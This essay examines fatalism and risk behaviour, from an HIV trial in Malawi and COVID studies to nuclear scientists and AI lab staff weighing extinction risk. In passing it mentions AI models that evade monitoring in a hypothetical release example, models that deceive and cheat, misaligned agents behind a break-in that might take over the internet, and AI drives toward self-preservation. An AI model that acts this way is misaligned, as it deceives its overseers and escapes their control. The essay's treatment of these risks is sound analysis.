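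A selfish person who believes their own share is too small to matter is nearly right, as in the earlier example of a million campaigners. But someone who says "my part won't matter" may be forgetting the benefit to everyone else, which was far larger in that example.

### How a higher risk can make people less careful

People usually take more care when they think a danger is greater. But if they think it is great enough, taking care can seem pointless, and they can be right about that.

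Suppose each exposure to a virus carries a chance *x* of infection, and a person has already had *n* exposures without knowing whether they caught it. The chance that they escaped every time is (1 − *x*)^*n*. One more exposure can harm them only if they did, so it adds

*x*(1 − *x*)^*n*

to their chance of being infected. As *x* rises, the next exposure becomes more dangerous, but the person is also less likely to have anything left to protect. The added risk peaks when *x* is 1/(*n* + 1), and then falls. For someone with ten past exposures, the peak is at about 9 percent.

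| Risk from each exposure | Chance of infection after ten exposures | Risk added by one more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 |
| 9% | 61% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 |

People should therefore become more careful when they raise their estimate from 1 to 9 percent, but less careful when they raise it from 9 to 50 percent. Unavoidable future exposures have the same effect as past ones.

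This reasoning works only for harm that either happens or doesn't. It doesn't apply to global warming, because each further tenth of a degree does more damage, however much the world has already warmed. But extinction is all or nothing. Suppose ten companies are each building an AI system with an independent 50 percent chance of causing extinction. If one company stops, humanity's chance of survival rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Developers who say that others will build the technology anyway reason similarly. But a law that reduced the risk from each company to 1 percent would raise the chance of survival to 90 percent, so people who see no point in one company stopping still have good reason to support a rule that covers all ten.

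### A trial in Malawi

In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (2022), the economist Jason Kerwin describes a 2012 trial in 70 villages in southern Malawi that tested whether people behave this way. In the villages that received no new information, people put the chance of catching HIV from one act of unprotected sex with an infected partner at 74 percent on average. The true figure is about one in a thousand.

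In half of the villages, interviewers told people the true average risk of transmission in a couple where one partner has HIV, about 10 percent a year. They interviewed 1,292 people before this and again one to four months later. On average, the information increased sexual activity by 11 percent, as one would expect when people learn that sex is less dangerous than they thought.

But people who had started with the most extreme beliefs did the opposite. Kerwin ranked everyone by their initial estimate of their chance of catching HIV from one unprotected act with an attractive local person. The information reduced sexual activity by 49 percent in the top tenth and raised it by an average of 15 percent in the other nine groups. Apparently, people who had thought they were doomed learned that they might not be, so they had a reason to be careful.

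Some of Kerwin's other results fit this explanation. Within the top tenth, the fall was larger among people who had been more sexually active before the trial, and so had more past exposures. The information also made people in this group about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had since taken an HIV test. Kaler and Watkins (2010), in *Asking God about the date you will die*, had found that people in rural Malawi were reluctant to be tested because they thought the result would inevitably be positive. However, people in Kerwin's study district report far more tests than official records show.

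The main result depends on only 112 people. Those who received the information went from 1.7 to 0.9 sexual acts a week, while those who did not went from 1.9 to 2.6, so nearly half of the difference came from an increase in the comparison group. Kerwin thinks this increase also reflects fatalism, but in a group this small some of it could be chance. He also could not assign people's initial beliefs at random, and those in the top tenth were older and had been sexually active for longer. However, he had chosen his main measures in an earlier paper, which left him less freedom to pick those with striking results, and the effect remained after a correction for testing ten groups.

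The pattern doesn't match the formula very well. For people with many past exposures, the formula predicts that caution will start to fall at quite a low risk and decline gradually. In the trial, the response reversed abruptly, and only among people who had put the risk above about 80 percent. Kerwin suggests that people may think of exposure as safe up to some point and certain to infect them after it. The trial is fairly good evidence that fatalism about a disease can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that people become fatalistic by calculating.

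### Fatalism early in the COVID-19 pandemic

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied 3,610 people in the United States and Britain in late March 2020. Without further information, participants thought on average that one infected person would infect about 28 others, while expert estimates ranged from one to six. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the number was two and another that it was five, and gave a third group no figure.

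Comparing people who believed different things wouldn't have isolated the effect of beliefs, because anxious people, for example, might both overestimate the danger and wash their hands more. The random messages were used to get around this problem. People who read "five" gave estimates about 5.1 higher, on average, than people who read "two", and were 2.3 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting high-risk people over the next week. Dividing 2.3 by 5.1 gives a fall in that likelihood of about 0.45 percentage points for each additional person they thought someone would infect. Economists call the random message an *instrumental variable*. The method gives the right answer only if the message affected people's willingness to avoid these meetings solely through their beliefs about infectiousness. That might not hold if, for example, the higher figure also made some people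 trust the experts less.

Akesson and his co-authors call this result the "fatalism effect". The effect was small. About 91 percent of people who read "five" were willing to avoid high-risk people, compared with 93 percent of those who read "two". The difference was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons, which covered three precautions over two periods. They also measured only what people said they would do. The theory predicts that the effect will be concentrated among people who began with the highest estimates, but Kerwin points out that they did not find this pattern. However, they had recorded initial estimates for only half the sample.

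Most research finds instead that people protect themselves more when they see a risk as greater. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) combined experiments that had succeeded in making people see a risk as greater. On average, protective behaviour rose by 0.23 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise have taken a precaution, this effect would raise the share to about 59 percent. The effect was larger when the experiments also increased people's confidence that they could protect themselves. But an average can hide a fatalistic minority. In Kerwin's study, too, people were more careful on average when they saw the risk as greater.

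Other pandemic studies also found the usual response. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which some participants read that American cases were doubling every three days. This helped correct their underestimates of how quickly the virus was spreading and made them more supportive of distancing. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports that people became less willing to attend risky events after learning their chance of exposure, especially if they had underestimated it. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, found that awareness of the risk and protective behaviour rose together among 1,591 people in the United States, though news and new government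 rules could have caused both.

The table of exposures suggests how these results could all be right. People who start with a low estimate of their risk have good reason to take more care when it rises, but people who already think infection is nearly certain don't have that reason. The growth experiment and the website corrected people who had underestimated the danger, whereas Akesson's participants had greatly overestimated how infectious the virus was. This explanation would be more convincing if a single study had found both responses to the same message.

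Hayes and Clerk tried directly to make people more fatalistic. Some of their participants read an article arguing that the virus was unstoppable, which made them slightly more fatalistic but did not change their intentions to keep their distance and stay at home. An article arguing that distancing worked made people slightly less fatalistic and strengthened those intentions. Across the whole sample, fatalism and intentions had a very strong negative correlation of −0.78. That figure is hard to interpret because the fatalism questionnaire included statements such as "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and anyone who agreed with that would be unlikely to say they planned to keep their distance.

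### Belief that the world will end

Many people expect a much larger disaster than a pandemic. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,409 US adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime.

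The researchers asked how soon the end of the world would come, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much personal control people had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a massive part of the national budget or imposing martial law (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

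If expecting the end made people give up, those who thought it was near should have supported less action. They supported more. People who thought a divine force would cause the end supported less, which is what one would expect if they thought human effort couldn't change it. People who felt they had some control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic action by governments, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

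It is harder to explain why people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they expect a utopia afterwards and believe they have a part to play. That could explain their tolerance, but not why they would want the government to prevent the disaster.

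These are correlations from a survey, so they can't show that beliefs about the end of the world change what people support. The patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but something else could still explain them. For instance, people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire might agree both that the end is near and that the government should take extreme measures. A religious person may oppose martial law for reasons unrelated to God's plans. Supporting a measure in a survey takes little effort, so the study is weak evidence of who would volunteer or give money.

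Some people may not believe the predictions they endorse. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which 8 percent of people around the world named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished, as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. The essay concludes that they weren't really believers, and suggests that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way. It offers no data on borrowing, and people who gave the prophecy only a small chance of coming true had good reason not to borrow, though anyone nearly certain of it had seven months to act on that belief.

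### Climate doom

In 2021, the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-six percent said that climate change made them think humanity was doomed. The questions were mainly about feelings and views of governments, so the survey doesn't show whether those who felt doomed did less about the climate. In UC Irvine's article, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle the problem. His own survey gives little support for this, since people who thought the end was near wanted more action.

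How people respond to hopelessness seems to depend on what they feel hopeless about. In surveys of Americans reported in 2019, Jennifer Marlon and her colleagues found that people who doubted humanity would do enough about climate change tended to support climate policies more. Support tended to be lower among those who thought the problem was out of human hands or expected God or nature to solve it. Adam Mayer and Keith Smith also found, in surveys from several countries, that people who thought climate change was unstoppable did less about it.

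Fatalism may sometimes be an excuse. A man who doesn't want to give up flying can make himself feel better by deciding that the climate is beyond saving. Hayes and Clerk found a similar benefit during the pandemic, when more fatalistic people tended to report less fear but more depression. Fatalism can also come from bad experiences. People with fatalistic beliefs about health have more chronic illnesses, and some researchers wonder whether the illness came first.

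### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation he had co-founded. His pessimism was real, although the date and an April Fools' tag gave readers some room to treat the post as a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem in time. He suggested that people stop aiming to survive and instead try to die with more dignity, which they could earn by improving the odds of survival, even if those odds remained poor.

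He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would add about as much dignity as raising it from 1 to 2 percent. This measure ranks projects with known effects in the same order as ordinary probability does, so its main purpose seems to be keeping up morale when every available improvement looks tiny.

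The essay is extremely pessimistic but not fatalistic in the sense used here, because it tells readers that their work can still change the odds. Even cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $4.8 trillion to Americans at the rate used earlier.

Critics objected to both the tone and the forecast. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win, and Ladish thought people would choose better plans by looking for their outs than by preparing to lose well. That June, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded to Yudkowsky's longer list of reasons for expecting disaster. He agreed with many of the reasons but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in the conclusion.

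Yudkowsky had partly anticipated Ladish's advice. He warned that people who plan only for worlds in which they can win tend to make one convenient assumption after another. A plan that needs three independent assumptions to hold, each with a 30 percent chance, will work less than 3 percent of the time. But people can play to their outs and still remember how unlikely those outs are. A player with one winning card left in the deck should play for it while knowing that it probably won't come.

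It isn't clear whether the essay discouraged people from working on AI safety or moved them to start. Yudkowsky didn't give up. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

### Telling despair from accurate pessimism

Even if "we're probably doomed," it doesn't follow that "there's no point in trying," because an action can reduce a risk that remains high. A patient with a 90 percent chance of dying has excellent reason to take a drug that cuts that chance to 80 percent.

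Asking people what difference they think an action would make is therefore more useful than asking how likely they think disaster is. A pessimist should be able to name something that would help if it happened, such as a treaty that the major powers kept. A person in despair may reject every suggestion, including ones they have never considered. But the answers may still not distinguish pessimism from despair, because people can reach a conclusion by feeling hopeless and then find reasons for it.

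Their private plans give another clue. Suppose a woman says there is no point in writing to her senator because AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she has also stopped paying into her pension, she is at least acting on her forecast. If she is still saving hard for the 2050s, she may be using the forecast mainly to avoid writing the letter. She could be saving in case she is wrong, but that doubt is also a reason to write.

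The best test is to change what people believe about their chances and see whether they respond, as Kerwin did in Malawi. Researchers could find people who expect extinction from AI and say that nothing will help, then give half of them good evidence that a particular measure is more likely to pass than they thought. Accurate pessimists should become more willing to spend an evening campaigning for it, while people in despair might accept the evidence and still stay at home. If no available measure has any real chance of working, though, both groups will stay at home, and the pessimists will be right to do so.

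## How people who work on dangerous technology live with the risk

A voter who fears AI can do very little about it alone. An engineer who trains the most advanced models knows more about the danger and can affect it directly by refusing a task, reporting a fault or leaving. Ignorance and helplessness are therefore weaker explanations for why these engineers carry on as before. But they also earn their living from the work, often enjoy it, and spend their days with colleagues who do it too.

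### Nuclear strategists and weapons designers

In 1984, the social scientist Carol Cohn attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy, then spent about a year at a university centre among civilian defence analysts. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she describes how they talked. A "countervalue attack" meant destroying cities, and "collateral damage" meant dead civilians. They called bombs "clean" if they released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. Cohn liked many of the analysts and did not find them callous.

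She learned the analysts' language so that she could argue with them, and found that it changed her thinking. It was fun to speak, and it made her feel less afraid. But she could hardly express her concerns in it. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. When she used ordinary words, the analysts treated her as ignorant. She also noticed that their discussions of nuclear war were about which weapons would survive, and that she could follow these discussions for a long time without thinking about people.

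Cohn could describe this change from her own experience, which an interviewer could not have done. But she had no comparison group, and abstract language has ordinary uses too. Diplomats who negotiated limits on missiles also needed precise words for warheads and launchers. To find out whether the vocabulary affects decisions, researchers could describe the same strike to analysts in abstract and in plain language and compare the analysts' recommendations.

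In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, did fieldwork among nuclear weapons designers around the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He published it as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. The scientists included liberals and regular churchgoers, and many had thought about the ethics of their work. They generally believed that nuclear weapons prevented war, so a warhead did its job if nobody ever used it. New recruits came to share this view gradually, through their colleagues and the work itself. Secrecy limited what they could discuss at home. Underground tests reassured them, because each device that behaved as predicted made the weapons seem more controllable.

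Gusterson thought that these scientists had learned to feel safe around nuclear weapons, much as activists had learned to fear them. He did not think they were suppressing terror, as Lifton's idea of numbing would suggest. His account leaves open which group was right. The scientists could have been right that deterrence prevents war but wrong that it needed another new warhead.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a better test of whether people act on the reasons they give. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Others may not have known what he knew, but everyone knew that Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project still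 tested its first bomb two months later.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and some feared for their careers. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, which was a serious reason but not the one they had joined for.

### Moral disengagement

Most people avoid doing things they would condemn themselves for. The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the term *moral disengagement* for how people do such things without condemning themselves. They can give a harmful act a worthy purpose, use a mild name for it, or compare it with something worse. They can hold a superior responsible, or share the responsibility among a group. They can also play down the harm, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them.

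In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. Students chose stronger shocks when the level would be the average of three people's choices than when each student was individually responsible for it. They also chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the victims as animals.

Bandura later helped survey staff at American prisons that carried out executions. The executioners agreed with more of the morally disengaged statements than other guards did, while staff who comforted the prisoners and families agreed with fewer. Carrying out executions is closer to weapons work than the shock experiment was, but people who already found executions easy to justify may have been more willing to join the execution team.

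The theory describes how a reason helps the person who holds it, but the reason can still be correct. A surgeon also cites a worthy purpose for cutting people open. An engineer who says "we build it so that someone worse doesn't" cites a worthy purpose and compares the work with something worse, but that doesn't make the engineer wrong.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The same problem can arise in a company.

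Suppose an AI company is about to release a model. An evaluator accurately reports that it evades monitoring in 2 percent of tests. A manager sees that the previous model did so in 3 percent, and records an improvement. A safety committee, asked only whether the new model is riskier than the last one, answers no. The chief executive reads "no increase in risk" and approves the release. They have all done their jobs, but the company has approved the model without anyone deciding that a 2 percent rate is acceptable.

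This differs from diffusion of responsibility because each person in the chain may feel fully responsible for their own step. It can also lead to the normalisation of deviance, since the next committee will compare its model with this one. Thompson argued that officials who share a decision remain responsible for what they personally contribute and could have foreseen. Here, that would include whoever gave the committee such a narrow question, and any member who noticed it was too narrow and kept quiet.

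### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers seem to give conflicting estimates of how many fear extinction. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. But in a survey led by University College London, only about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

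The same people could give both answers, as in the 1980s polls on nuclear war. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent but is certain that AI is already spreading misinformation may well name misinformation as the main worry.

But a researcher who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first, since a 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths. So extinction may not be the first danger many researchers think of. Some may also have written "5 percent" or "10 percent" because they were asked for a number and zero seemed dogmatic. The two surveys also had different samples.

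*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent, with drives such as self-preservation. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought a 2 percent risk was worth concern but often heard others put it at 50 percent.

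Many participants knew little about AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

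There is only weak evidence that familiarity with safety concepts affects how much people worry about AI. The correlation in Field's survey was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Much of the correlation could come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the concepts and were far more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read one of several short articles on AI, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control, and their opinions barely changed. But a few minutes' reading is a limited test, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey.

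### The statements of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 people at the leading AI companies expressed concern publicly by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, another signatory, hoped that the statement would make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. The statement could also reduce pluralistic ignorance, because each signatory could see that more than a thousand others had signed.

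Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). In another post, he said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

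The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His figure is a personal judgement, but it is higher than the 10 percent used earlier to work out how much a person should change their life.

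At the rate used there, cutting the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $48 billion to Americans. That gives a safety researcher who can do it an excellent reason to keep working, but a researcher whose work raises the risk by the same amount has an equally good reason to stop. So the important question for someone like Hubinger is whether Anthropic's work makes extinction more or less likely overall.

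Amodei responded within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over much of the internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination.

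Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on making AI models more capable might be necessary. Paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei told CNN he mostly agreed with Coxon, yet proposed to keep building. Amodei did not want to halt training, but he thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that really do deceive and cheat.

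### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment projects.

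Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But Lifland estimates that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Amodei's company continued its other research (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

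Both could be right, because a delay can shrink a company's lead while hardly slowing the field. The benefit is also more than a few days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to do more than the training delay. He estimates that keeping the promise throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the promise hopelessly inadequate and compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

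The delay is still evidence that public alarm and internal concern can change what a company does, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the events of September contributed. Less than two weeks before announcing the delay, Anthropic had also completed a record stock market flotation that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In September, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the flotation.

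### Influence from inside

One reason for staying is that insiders can make the technology safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on who builds it and how, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei believes that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

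Outsiders could check whether Anthropic influences other companies by listing its safety practices and recording when other companies adopted them. Some companies might have adopted them anyway because of a new law or an embarrassing incident, so the list would also have to include practices that Anthropic did not pioneer, for comparison. A company might also adopt a practice but stop following it when it becomes expensive.

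Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. An employee therefore has to subtract the harm of that speedup from the good the strategy does. The result may differ between employees of the same company. Someone who tests models for deception might do a great deal of good even if the company as a whole does harm, while someone in pretraining mainly makes the models more capable. An employee should also consider who would replace them, because staying achieves little if the replacement would raise the same objections.

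### The race argument

According to the race argument, a careful company that stops only hands the lead to a careless one. Coxon, as quoted by paddo, described this as the reasoning inside Anthropic, where he said people believe that "no one else will act responsibly". Amodei says his strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

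An example shows when the argument works. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20 percent if a rival does. The careful company has a 40 percent chance of being first if its staff stay and a 30 percent chance if they leave. The total risk is then 16 percent if they stay and 17 percent if they leave, so they should stay.

But the staff's work also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. If this adds more than one percentage point to the risk regardless of who wins, they should leave. The argument also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals. People at several companies may believe theirs is the most careful, but at most one group can be right.

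Staff also need to consider whether stopping would change what rivals do. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the view that companies that take the danger seriously must stop unilaterally and that their employees should quit. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop and spend their lead on alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence. Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is equivalent to openly racing to dominate the technology.

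Only Alexander's plan requires the leader to stop just before the finish. Until then, an outsider would see the same behaviour under either plan. By the time anyone could tell which plan a company had been following, it might be too late to object.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests how a company could find out earlier whether its rivals would stop too. It would pause its capabilities research for a while, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stopped. If rivals joined in, the belief that nobody else would stop would be proved wrong, and if they didn't, the company would have lost some of its lead but would still be competing. Irving accepts that ambiguous signs would make it hard to judge whether rivals had responded. Anthropic's six-week delay isn't a clear test of his idea, because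 the company's research continued and the delay did not depend on what others did.

Lifland and his colleagues want American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They think research should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. They accept that a rival could make a pause impossible to sustain, but they don't think anyone has shown this yet.

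### Expected benefits

Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

This is a good reason to build AI eventually, but a weaker reason to build it quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points, it would save slightly more lives than that on average, because eight billion people are alive. Even if AI could prevent every death, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 0.75 points. Counting future generations too would make the case for delay stronger.

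If delaying by a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei thinks, the medical benefits are no reason not to delay. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably disagree, because a risk that small can't fall by 0.4 percentage points. Someone with a sick parent might also want the cure sooner, however much a delay would benefit everyone else.

### Sound reasons and rationalisations

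All three reasons are convenient for people whose salaries and shares depend on the work. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to accept evidence more easily when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the industry can regulate itself, because its commercial interests conflict with restraint.

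In a 1995 experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues, people read about a real lawsuit, guessed what the judge had awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Accurate guesses earned a bonus. Among people who learned which side they were on before reading, those on the plaintiff's side guessed about $18,500 higher than those on the defendant's side. Among those who learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Everyone had the same documents and the same incentive to be accurate, so knowing their side while reading seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

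An AI researcher who accepts a well-paid job before considering the arguments for staying is in the position of the first group. Hubinger says openly that the danger is large, so if motivated reasoning affects him, it is more likely to affect his view of whether Anthropic reduces the danger than his view of how large the danger is.

People who resign can be biased too, because giving up a career gives them a motive to believe that staying was indefensible. Coxon left before his first shares vested, according to paddo, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices suggest that people are sincere, but they can still be wrong about the effects of what they do.

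One way to tell a sound reason from a rationalisation is to see whether the person changes their mind when the facts behind it change. Someone who stays because of the race should want to stop if the main rivals agree to a pause that inspectors can verify. Someone who instead finds a new reason to continue resembles the scientists who kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Such a promise is much easier to check if the company states in advance what evidence would convince it.

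Researchers could also ask applicants to AI companies whether each company makes the world safer, ask again a year later, and compare those who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed one. If the new employees had come to think better of their company, it could be because they had seen good work from the inside or because they now had a reason to think well of it. To tell which, researchers could ask both groups to predict whether the company would keep specific safety promises. Employees who are better informed should predict more accurately than rejected applicants. Employees who are rationalising should expect the company to keep promises that it later breaks.

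## What frightening and hopeful messages do in experiments

When he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon warned of a danger that few of his readers could do much about. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health risks such as smoking, cancer and HIV. Some think that frightening people who feel helpless does no good and may do harm.

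### Controlling the danger or the fear

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte turned this idea into the *extended parallel process model*. According to the model, someone who reads a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident of both try to control the danger. The others try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing down the risk and rejecting the message as examples of how they do this.

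Suppose two smokers read a leaflet saying that cigarettes will probably kill them. One thinks he could quit with nicotine patches, so the warning gives him a reason to buy some. The other has failed to quit six times and decides that the statistics are exaggerated. A more frightening leaflet would make the first more likely to buy patches and the second more likely to throw it away. The model therefore predicts that the effect of fear depends on efficacy, and researchers must vary both to test this.

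### Why two reviews disagree

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If half of people would otherwise have followed the advice, this effect would raise the share to about 61 percent. The effect was 0.43 when messages also said that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when they did not. The researchers found no kind of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

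Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more cautious conclusion from only six studies. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy (people's confidence that they can protect themselves) was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, and then by 0.71 standard deviations. They advise campaigners to use threats only if a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

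The reviews differ mainly in which experiments they accepted. Tannenbaum and colleagues included any experiment that compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They averaged these outcomes within each sample, so a study of whether students disapproved of speeding could count as much as a study of whether people went for a vaccination. Peters and his co-authors accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and recorded what people did. That is a much better test of Witte's model, but it rests on only six studies.

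The reviews also measured low efficacy differently. A driver who reads about road deaths already knows that seat belts work and how to fasten one, so he has high efficacy even if the message mentions neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues would have classed that message as having no efficacy statement. An experiment that varies efficacy can tell people that the action is difficult or unreliable. Both reviews could therefore be right. Fear appeals may help on average, because most people already know what to do about the dangers that researchers choose to study, but still fail with people who feel helpless.

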